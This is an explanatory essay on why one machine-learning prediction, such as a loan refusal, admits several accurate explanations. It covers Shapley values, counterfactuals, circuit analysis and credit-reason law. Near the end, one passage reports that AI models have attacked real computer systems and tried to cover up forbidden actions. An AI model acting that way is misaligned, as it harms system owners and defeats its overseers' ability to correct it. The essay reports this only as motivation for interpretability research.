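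## Why one machine-learning prediction has several accurate explanations

Suppose a lender's model gives each loan applicant points for income and points for credit history, and approves the loan if the total is at least 10. An applicant with 4 points for income and 3 for credit history has a total of 7, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender knows every input this decision depended on, whereas nobody knows every condition behind a house fire. But when the applicant asks why the loan was refused, the lender must still choose whether to mention the income, the credit history or both.

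A prediction can have several accurate explanations for three reasons. The output usually depends on several inputs, as the refusal does. Different methods for explaining outputs measure different things. Several models may also predict equally well but work differently. Only the first reason raises Mill's problem in its pure form, because everyone can agree on the facts and still have to choose which to mention. When methods or models disagree, somebody may have the facts wrong.

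### One refusal with two reasons

The applicant would have got the loan with 3 more income points or with 3 more history points. Computer scientists call a statement like this a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If points come in whole numbers, 2 more income points and 1 more history point would also have been just enough, as would 1 more income point and 2 more history points. All four statements are true. The refusal needed both the low income and the poor history, as a fire needs both the match and the dry leaves.

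A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Many attribution methods need a baseline, the input or population of inputs to compare the applicant with. Suppose the lender's applicants average 8 income points and 4 history points, while those who only just passed average 5 and 6.

| Baseline | Average points (income, history) | Applicant's income shortfall | Applicant's history shortfall | Main reason for the low score |
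|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8, 4 | 4 | 1 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | 5, 6 | 1 | 3 | History |

Both answers are correct because each explains the applicant's score relative to a different group. The applicant scored 5 points lower than the average applicant, mostly because of income, and 4 points lower than applicants who barely passed, mostly because of history.

Even the direction of an input's effect can depend on the baseline. If the applicants the lender refused average 2 history points, this applicant's 3 points are an advantage over them. So it can be accurate to say that the history counted against the applicant relative to one baseline and in the applicant's favour relative to another. But it would be wrong to conclude that a better history would have lowered the score, because in this model more history points always raise it.

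The shares also change if we explain the decision instead of the score. If we give the average applicant this applicant's income, the score falls from 12 to 8 and the loan is refused. If we instead give the average applicant this applicant's history, the score falls only to 11 and the loan is still approved. Income therefore accounts for four fifths of the difference in score but all of the change from approval to refusal.

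### Several sufficient parts of one image

A photograph has far more inputs than a loan application. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) look for sets of pixels that are just enough for a classifier to give the same label when a masking colour covers the rest of the picture. They tested a standard classifier, ResNet50, on 3,923 images. For 1,871 images (48 per cent), they found at least two such sets that did not overlap, even when each set had to keep 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. Without that requirement, the figure rose to 92 per cent.

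If two separate patches of a picture are each enough for the label "peacock", the structure is disjunctive, as with the two fatal diseases. Sometimes nothing distinguishes one sufficient set of pixels from another. Chockler and colleagues imagine a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. For an all-green image of ten pixels, any five are sufficient, so there are 252 explanations.

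In other cases the choice affects what people learn. ResNet50 labelled one photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient patches included part of the racket, but a third showed only part of the player's shorts. The classifier's confidence was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either piece of the racket (about 0.23). All three explanations are accurate, but anyone who saw only a piece of the racket would have missed that the classifier had wrongly learned to identify a racket from shorts.

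These explanations also depend on a baseline, since a patch that is enough against one masking colour may not be enough against another.

### Whether inputs cause predictions

Chockler and colleagues treat the pixels as causes of the label. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that this is a mistake, because models are mathematical objects, which have no causes or effects. If so, Mill's argument about causes might not apply to predictions.

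Buijsman argues first that a model approximates a mathematical function, and that people who ask for an explanation want to understand that function, not the electrical processes in a chip. The second argument is that a model is software, an abstract specification that many computers can run. If a faulty computer running a loan model added 4 and 3, got 12, and approved an applicant as a result, we would say that the computer had gone wrong, not that the model approves the applicant.

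Other philosophers disagree. Buijsman quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that feeding a mammogram into a neural network and the operations of its layers "are causal processes". Buijsman accepts that these processes happen whenever a computer runs a model but denies that they are part of the model.

Buijsman still accepts, though, that outputs depend on inputs, in the sense that a different input could have given a different output. This dependence is enough to raise Mill's problem again. The applicant would have passed with a higher income or a better history, and we still have to decide which to mention, whether or not we call them causes.

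Giving up causes creates another difficulty, because equations can be solved in either direction. From a total of 7 and a history of 3, we can calculate an income of 4, yet the total does not explain the income. Some philosophers reply that the dependence runs one way, because many different inputs could produce a given output. This reply fails because, as Buijsman points out, software can already calculate the single smallest change of input that would give a desired output. The direction comes instead from the order of execution. Any computer that runs the model must read the inputs before it calculates the output, and changing the output by hand would not change the inputs.

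This solution relies on the order of events in real computers, so the two views are closer than they first seem. They may also be about different things. The value of a function at (4, 3) has no cause, but the lender's refusal was an event that happened partly because somebody had entered those two numbers.

On either view, the inputs that a prediction depends on may not be causes of what it predicts. People with few income points may often fail to repay their loans for reasons other than low income. Inputs can also affect one another outside the model. Someone whose income rises may pay off debts and so improve their credit history. It is true of the model that three more income points would have been enough, but we can't infer from this everything that would happen if the applicant found a better job. Chockler and colleagues assume that changing one pixel leaves the others as they were,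 which they defend for images but not for tables of data.

### The many Shapley values

The most popular attributions use the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory about dividing a joint cost or gain among players. When we apply it to a model, the features take the place of the players. We start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much each one changes the output. Each feature's share is its average change over all possible orders. For feature i this is

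φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

If "absent" means having the baseline's value, the order makes no difference in the loan model, because the model just adds up the features' contributions. Replacing the average applicant's income with this applicant's always lowers the score by 4, and replacing the history always lowers it by 1. So the shortfalls in the table above are exactly the Shapley shares for each baseline, without the minus signs.

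*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which the order does matter. The output is the cube of the sum of two inputs. The baseline is (0, 0) and the inputs are 5 and 1, so the output is 216. If we add the 5 first, it contributes 125, and if we add it second, it contributes 215. Its Shapley share is the average, 170, which leaves 46 for the other input. Another method, integrated gradients, raises both inputs together in tiny steps and adds up the effect of each, which gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to 216, and both methods describe the same function correctly, but they use different rules to divide an effect that the inputs produce jointly.

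Supporters of the Shapley value point out that it is the only method that satisfies four reasonable conditions, such as giving no credit to a player who makes no difference. But the proof assumes that v(S) is already defined, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can be defined in several ways, depending on how we treat a feature as absent. We can replace the feature's value with the baseline's value, or we can average the model's output over everyone in the data who shares the features that are present. The results can differ greatly, so the proof does not single out one explanation.

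The averaging version can even give credit to a feature that the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model that used only three of the ten features in data from diabetes patients, and the averaging version still gave shares to the other seven. Those shares may correctly measure what we can learn about the prediction from knowing a feature, but they don't show which features the model uses. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data made this version give all ten features equal shares, because no two patients then had exactly the same values. Those equal shares are an artefact of the calculation, whatever question we are asking.

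For loan refusals, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever the applicant cannot change. If our applicant cannot change the history, we might use (8, 3) as the baseline. Income then gets the whole shortfall of 5 − 1 = 4 points, and history gets none. But 3 more history points would still have got the applicant the loan, so a share of zero doesn't show that an input was irrelevant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that such shares do not in general serve the purpose people use them for, and advises against them except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

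### When methods disagree

Different methods can describe even the loan model in different ways.

| What the method reports | Income | History |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: change in the score for each extra point | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley shares, compared with all applicants | −4 | −1 |
| Shapley shares, compared with applicants who just passed | −1 | −3 |
| Extra points needed to pass if only this input changes | 3 | 3 |

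Every number in this table is correct, but someone asking which input matters more could use it to answer "income", "history" or "neither". These answers no longer conflict once we state what each number measures.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often found that explanation methods disagreed about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

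They then compared six popular methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, two methods that scored whole regions ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

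Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, integrated gradients consistently disagreed with plain gradients but agreed with gradients multiplied by the input. The loan model shows the same pattern, since integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give 4 and 3. Some methods are also approximations. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for similar inputs, and the fit can be poor if the real model is complicated. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement tended to be at least as great for a neural network as for a simpler model, which might mean more errors. Their measures don't show how much of the disagreement came from errors and how much from measuring different things.

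They also showed practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. In 68 per cent of responses, the practitioners thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they described how they resolve such conflicts, 86 per cent of their answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or to saying they didn't know. Always using a favourite method is predictable, like naming causes in alphabetical order, but it doesn't justify the choice.

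*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that controls how much explanation methods disagree. That may make the explanations less confusing, but methods can agree and still be wrong about what the user wants to know.

### Correct attributions and wrong conclusions

Suppose a different model uses income alone. It gives the applicant, who has 4 income points, a score 4 lower than that of the baseline applicant, who has 8. The attribution for income is therefore −4. This attribution depends only on the scores at 4 and 8 income points, so the applicant can't conclude from it that earning a little more would help. The score might rise steadily between 4 and 8, or it might fall at 5 before rising again, in which case one more income point would lower the applicant's score.

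Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general result. It covers any attribution method that meets two conditions:

- The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

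Both integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value, meet these conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant. So a test that uses only the attribution and must work for every model in the class can do no better than guess whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem does not apply to the loan example, because linear models are not flexible enough.

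The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work well on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to a feature, and in which direction to change that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

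The attribution of −4 is still true, because the applicant scores 4 less than the baseline and income accounts for the difference. But it is a mistake to treat it as an answer to a question about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. For example, an applicant who wonders whether one more income point would help can run the model with income set to 5.

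*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated. It instead attributes shares of the prediction to groups of features. Someone explaining the prediction must still choose which groups to mention, but groups may be more sensible candidates than single features.

### Explanations of a network's internal workings

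Researchers also try to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. They often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own, and then try to say what its neurons compute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this method gives a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, and then checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with about 536 acceptable interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. When they widened the network's two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000.

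This problem differs from Mill's. In Hanson's example, the planner and the carriage-builder can both be right about the road death. Méloux and colleagues, however, fixed the behaviour to explain and the standard for explaining it, and deliberately looked for explanations that conflict. If a network reaches its answer by one series of logical steps, an account that describes different steps is wrong, even if it predicts every output.

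Sometimes explanations conflict because they are presented as more complete than they are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does one containing only B. Each circuit is correct as a description of one sufficient path, but neither is the whole mechanism, and an experiment can show this. Setting A to 0 in the full network doesn't change the output, because B still carries the input, but in the circuit with only A, the output becomes 0.

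The components researchers find can also depend on the experiment they choose. They may damage a component in a working network to see whether the answer fails, or restore it in a damaged network to see whether the answer returns. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when all the components are needed, damaging them finds every one and restoring them finds only the output, and these results are reversed when the components work in parallel. A component missing from one experiment's results may therefore still be causally relevant.

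Other explanations differ only in how they describe the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that does nothing, or expressing the same quantities in different coordinates, gives a formally different circuit that is just as faithful to the network.

Newer studies find that a language model's answer can also have several explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the model must think of Simba to reach the answer "Scar". Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they have when the model is asked only who the main character is, and this usually moved the answer back to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Among the questions where changing all 12 neurons changed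 the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for a second and 7 of 8 for a third. Yavuz inferred these changes from the scores of the first words of the two answers and did not check the separate subsets by generating full answers.

In another experiment, the neurons' importance depended on the baseline. Setting 12 of a small model's neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities. Giving them the values they had for *other* capital questions made almost no difference, because those values hardly varied from question to question. Like the oxygen in a house fire, these neurons mattered to the answer but did not explain why the model answered "Paris" to one question and "Stockholm" to another.

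*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", running the same circuit-finding software with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. According to the most common statement (41 per cent), the behaviour arises mainly in widely spread parts of the early layers. According to the next most common (28 per cent), it arises in a few parts of the late layers.

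Some of the variation came from differences in circuit size. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and ignoring size in the statements, reduced the disagreement to 27 per cent. That was less than for random circuits, so the analyses detected something about the model. But two circuits typically shared only 4 per cent of their connections, and their functions were almost unrelated, so they were not one mechanism under different descriptions. Each may be an accurate result for its own settings, but without the settings, "mainly in the early layers" and "mainly in the late layers" contradict each other. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so larger models might give more consistent results.

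### Different models with the same prediction

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models can often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several people give conflicting accounts of one event.

Suppose the lender has a second model that ignores income, approves anyone with at least 5 history points, and has predicted past repayments just as accurately. It also refuses our applicant. But "3 more income points would have been enough" is true of the first model and false of the second. If the lender used the first model, an explanation taken from the second is wrong about this decision, however well the second model predicts. The same mistake can occur when someone explains a complicated model using a simpler one that usually gives the same outputs, because the two may reach them in different ways.

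If the lender wants to know why people fail to repay, the two models suggest rival hypotheses, and their equal accuracy so far does not settle which is right. An applicant with 9 income points and 3 history points would help test them, because the first model approves this person and the second does not. The choice of model determines whether that applicant gets a loan, whereas our original applicant is refused whether the explanation mentions income or history.

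## Choosing which explanation of a prediction to give

A lender that refuses a loan has to give a reason in the letter. The applicant in the loan example scored 4 points for income and 3 for credit history, needed 10, and would have passed with 3 more points from either. Each position on causal selection implies advice about which of the two the letter should mention.

### One refusal and several rules

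A follower of Mill would mention everything, or mention part and admit that it is only part. Mentioning everything takes one sentence with two inputs, but gets harder with more. If points come in whole numbers, there are 4 ways to make up the missing 3 points from two inputs, 220 from ten and 1,540 from twenty. "You needed 3 more points from anywhere" would still cover them all, but only because this model adds up its inputs. Few neural networks can be summarized so briefly, so a follower of Mill would usually have to give a partial explanation of their predictions and say that it is partial.

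Under each of the other positions, we pick one input, but we need a further fact to do so. Suppose that 5 per cent of applicants have 4 income points or fewer, a third have 3 history points or fewer, and this applicant's history is poor because of missed payments.

| Rule | Further fact | Reason to give |
|---|---|---|
| Name the statistically abnormal input | Such a low income is rarer than such a poor history | Income |
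| Name the normatively abnormal input | Missing the payments broke an agreement | History |
| Answer the applicant's contrast | A colleague with 4 income points and 7 history points got a loan | History |
| Answer the applicant's contrast | The applicant got a loan last year, with 8 income points and 3 history points | Income |
| Name what the applicant can change | The applicant lives on a fixed pension | History |

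Preferring the more stable factor doesn't give a single answer either, because stability depends on which cases we consider. An income of 4 leads to refusal whenever the history is below 6, and a history of 3 leads to refusal whenever the income is below 7. If 80 per cent of applicants have fewer than 6 history points and 25 per cent have fewer than 7 income points, low income is a much more stable cause across applicants. But suppose we consider only this applicant's possible scores next year, when overtime could put the income anywhere from 3 to 6 points and paying off a debt could put the history anywhere from 3 to 7. The history is then the more stable cause, because a history of 3 leads to refusal at every possible income, whereas an income of 4 is enough for a loan once the history reaches 6.

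All these reasons are true, so checking the facts won't settle which to give. The applicant's purpose settles some cases. Someone who plans to apply again needs to know what to change. But a pensioner who hears only about the history won't discover that the lender mistakenly recorded only half the pension. To catch that error, the pensioner needs to hear about the income, which the last rule in the table leaves out because nobody can change it.

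### Systems that select as people do

Miller proposes that AI systems should explain their decisions in the way people explain things to one another. He complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own sense of what a good explanation is, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. One of his main findings from the social sciences is that people select explanations "in a biased manner". He argues that these biases can improve how people deal with systems that explain themselves, so he does not conclude that machines should avoid them.

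He gets some support from the experiment in which listeners inferred from an explanation how normal the cause was. If people usually mention the rarer of two joint causes, an applicant who hears only about a poor history may infer that poor histories are unusual among applicants, when in the example they are common. A system that selects causes by some other rule can therefore mislead people who assume it follows the usual one.

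*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested one version of the proposal. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that gave its own verdict and highlighted the words behind it. In the selective version, a second model predicted which words people would consider relevant to the task and greyed out the others. It learned this from people's comments on the highlighting in a small sample of reviews.

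The clearest results come from comparing two groups of about 40 people. Both groups saw reviews picked at random, with the constraint that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

These figures imply that people accepted the AI's correct verdicts about as often in both groups (94 and 95 per cent), so nearly all the gain came from rejecting wrong ones more often. Most useful systems are wrong less often than this one was. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen only from about 90 to 92 per cent.

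The gain also depended on the reviews. When Lai and colleagues gave two other groups a fixed set of 20 reviews, selective explanations did not improve judgements in either group, and accuracy tended to be slightly lower. Yet people who saw the selective explanations still felt that they understood the AI better. In an earlier experiment with the same 20 reviews, participants chose the relevant words themselves. They too felt that they understood the AI better, and they also found it more useful, but their decisions were no better.

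A selection that people like can therefore mislead them. In one positive review, the AI had treated words such as "this" and "to" as signs of a negative opinion. The better selective version greyed them out, because people don't consider such words relevant to judging a film. That may help somebody judge the review, but those words were part of the basis for the AI's prediction, and a reader who overlooks them will think the AI is more sensible than it is. Under the same rule, an explanation of the tennis photograph would show the racket and hide the player's shorts.

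Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people who explain themselves seldom aim to help the listener find flaws in their reasoning, which is what a user of AI often needs. Their framework allows for other goals, such as picking out abnormal or changeable features, but the designer still has to know what the user wants to do with the explanation. An engineer looking for faults, for example, would often benefit most from seeing the words that people find irrelevant.

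Copying how people choose explanations creates another problem when the explanation concerns a person's conduct. People tend to pick whichever cause broke a rule. A system that did the same would tell loan applicants about their missed payments but not their income, even when either fewer missed payments or a higher income would have got them the loan. If people choose this way partly because they are assigning blame, the system would present a judgement of blame as a fact about the model.

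### Accuracy, simplicity and relevance

Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* sets out what makes an explanation good, rather than following how people choose one. It describes an idealised game in which players ask and answer questions about a prediction to find the best explanations of it. An explanation does well if it is simple, relevant to the person asking, and accurate about what would have happened had things been different. Watson and Floridi use decision theory to measure relevance, so the same explanation can be more relevant to one person than to another.

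The players keep every explanation that no other beats in one respect without losing in another. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier. Consider three letters to the loan applicant:

- "You needed 3 more points from income and history together."
- "You needed 3 more income points."
- "You needed 3 more income points or 3 more history points, and a combination would not have helped."

The players discard the letter about combinations because it is false and longer than the others. The letter that mentions only income answers fewer questions than the one that mentions both, but it may be more relevant to an applicant whose credit record won't change for years, so both letters remain. Watson and Floridi show that under certain conditions the game is almost sure to reach the frontier in a reasonable time, but somebody must still choose among the explanations on it. As with Franklin-Hall's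 ratio of stability to cost, that requires deciding how much one merit counts against another.

They also distinguish three reasons for wanting an explanation: to audit a model for unfairness, to check that it works for the right reasons, and to discover something about the world. One image classifier labelled every horse correctly in its first tests and then mislabelled every horse in a later set. Its training pictures of horses all carried a small watermark, and it had learned to recognise the watermark. Someone checking the model needs to know this, but someone who only wants to know what is in the photograph does not.

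Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask the same question about research into the internal workings of neural networks. They propose judging explanations of networks by virtues drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and the power to unify different findings. This could help rule out some of the tens of thousands of circuits and interpretations that fitted one tiny network, since many are needlessly complicated, but it can't show which of them is true of the network.

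Philosophers also disagree about where the virtues come from. Strevens, quoted in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, thinks philosophers should study how scientists communicate only in order to see past it, as astronomers study atmospheric distortion. The paper treats many of the virtues as by-products of speakers trying to be useful to listeners. If the paper is right, an engineer and a loan applicant can rank the same two explanations differently without either being mistaken. If Strevens is right, at most one of them is judging the explanations themselves, and the other is judging how well they suit an audience.

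### The reasons a lender must give

US law limits which explanation a lender may choose when it refuses credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, sets out how a lender may select those reasons.

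The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with repayment is obscure, as it might be for "age of automobile". The number of reasons isn't fixed, but the commentary says that giving more than four is "not likely to be helpful", which discourages the complete list that a follower of Mill might prefer. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

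The duty to give reasons applies even when the applicant can't change anything. A lender that automatically refuses minors has to tell a minor that age was the reason, even though the minor can only wait.

For scoring systems, the commentary says the lender may find the principal reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any method whose results are substantially similar to either. These are the two baselines in the loan example, where income is the main reason under one and history is the main reason under the other. With only two inputs, the choice hardly matters, because the lender can mention both in the letter. With more inputs, the letter may not cover them all, and the baseline can determine which ones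 are left out.

Suppose a lender scores six factors and requires 29 points. An applicant scores 16.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Savings | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Time in job | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Existing debts | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
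| Payment history | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Length of credit record | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the lender gives four reasons and compares the applicant with those who barely passed, the letter will list the length of the credit record, existing debts, payment history and time in the job. If it compares the applicant with everybody, the letter will list income, savings, time in the job and existing debts. Income is the first reason in the second letter but doesn't appear in the first. The rule against leaving out a principal reason doesn't seem to prevent this, since the comparison determines which reasons are principal.

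The commentary also assumes that each factor has its own score. In a neural network, the effect of one input often depends on the others, so a lender needs another method, such as Shapley values, to divide the score among the inputs, and the results can also differ.

The CFPB (2022) said in a press release that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even when they relied on complex algorithms, and it set out this view in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) addressed whether lenders that use AI could rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during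 its review.

The circulars interpreted the duty to give reasons but did not create it, so lenders still have to name the principal reasons, although they have lost some guidance on how to explain complicated models. The bureau has since changed Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026, but according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, the changes concern policies that unintentionally harm a protected group, the discouragement of applicants, and credit programmes for particular groups.

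Colorado will soon require something closer to what Mill advised. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. The pensioner whose lender recorded half the pension could find the error in such a list. But the list does not show which items made the difference, so a customer whose data is correct may learn little about why they were refused.

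The EU's Court of Justice has suggested another rule. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company doing the check had actually applied. It thought that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the original loan applicant, such an explanation could be "3 more history points would have been enough".

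This suggestion favours counterfactual explanations over feature attributions, but the lender still has to choose among the four smallest changes that would have got the applicant the loan. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It provides for explanations of the part a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions and of the decision's "main elements". Like "principal reasons", this phrase presupposes some way of telling which elements are the main ones.

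### When the explainer gains from the choice

The lender with six factors can calculate both comparisons before it writes to anyone. If it would rather not discuss income, perhaps because customers already accuse it of favouring the rich, it can compare this applicant with those who just passed. If income would be the next applicant's largest shortfall in that comparison, the lender can use the other one instead, and every letter would still be accurate.

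An explanation that highlights a few features has to leave out the rest. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) warn that choosing which features to highlight gives decision-makers a power that little restrains. They also doubt that every change in an input corresponds to something a person can sensibly do. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job to gain points for income will lose points for time in the job.

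Sebastian Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider cases where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. The explainer can choose the method, its settings and often the baseline, and there is usually no correct explanation for the recipient to check the result against. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot do what lawmakers want in these situations.

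This conclusion is stronger than the loan example supports. If the lender says that income was irrelevant, an auditor with access to the model can disprove this by raising the income by 3 points. Explanations can therefore still expose false statements. They are much less useful against a lender that says only true things, since the auditor would have to show that it should have said something else.

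At an inquest into a road death, the carriage-builder may blame the driver, and the driver's lawyer can blame the brakes in reply. Each side picks the causes that suit it, but the coroner hears both. An applicant refused a loan usually hears only from the lender, who chose which reason to give and knows all the alternatives. This imbalance seems a better argument for restricting the lender's choice than any general theory about which cause is the real one.

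### Fixing the rule in advance

One remedy is to make lenders choose their method before they see the applications and then apply it to everyone. They could then no longer switch baselines from one refusal letter to the next. Auditors could check whether a lender had kept to the rule by running the method again on a sample of refusals.

But a lender can still choose a rule for its effect on letters in general. For example, a lender that wants to avoid mentioning income could compare every applicant with those who just passed, if that comparison usually keeps income off the list.

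The lender can also change what counts as a factor. Suppose it has to compare applicants with the average of all applicants, and so must list income first for the applicant who scored 16. It could score salary, overtime, bonuses and other income separately, with this applicant 1 point below average on each. No applicant's total would change, but savings, time in the job and existing debts would become the top three reasons, and each kind of income would tie for fourth place with payment history and the length of the credit record. A rule for choosing reasons therefore also needs a rule for grouping the inputs.

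A fixed rule can still be a bad one, such as a rule of naming causes in alphabetical order. Even a sensible rule may suit most applicants but fail some. For example, a rule of naming inputs that applicants can change fails the pensioner whose income is recorded incorrectly.

These objections justify adding to the remedy rather than dropping it. Someone other than the lender, such as a regulator, could choose the comparison. The letter could also state the comparison, for example "compared with applicants who narrowly passed, your credit record is short". Readers could then see which question the reason answers, and wouldn't take it to mean that income didn't matter. Lenders could also publish how often each factor appears in their letters, which would reveal a rule that keeps one of the factors out of the letters.

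Lenders could also let applicants choose for themselves, by changing their own inputs and seeing the new result. The pensioner could keep the pension the same and try a better credit history, while someone with a job offer could try a higher income. Lenders may object that people would use such a tool to work out how the model makes decisions or to learn which false entries would get them a loan. Applicants would also learn only about the changes they think to try, so the tool is better as an addition to the letter than as a replacement.

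### Partial accounts of neural networks

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face a similar choice, though usually without a conflict of interest. Until recently, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted something like Mill's complete cause. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team hoped to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts and working out how they interact to produce its behaviour. Over the past year, the team has turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

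One reason for the change is that recent models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more of what goes wrong. Another is that models have done things nobody wanted, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation led it to act as it did. They need to find what made the model attack a system rather than leave it alone, and most of the network's workings would be the same in both cases. An explanation of that difference can be adequate without being complete, just as John's syphilis explains why he has paresis and his brother doesn't.

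Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. In December 2025, they reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering and were instead trying to solve particular problems directly.

Complete accounts may be within reach. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together almost at random. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hardly any neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99 per cent of them are easy to interpret. He presents his view as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the difficulty of complete accounts is less of a reason to settle for partial ones.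 Researchers would still need partial accounts for most purposes, as the lender does even with its two-input model.

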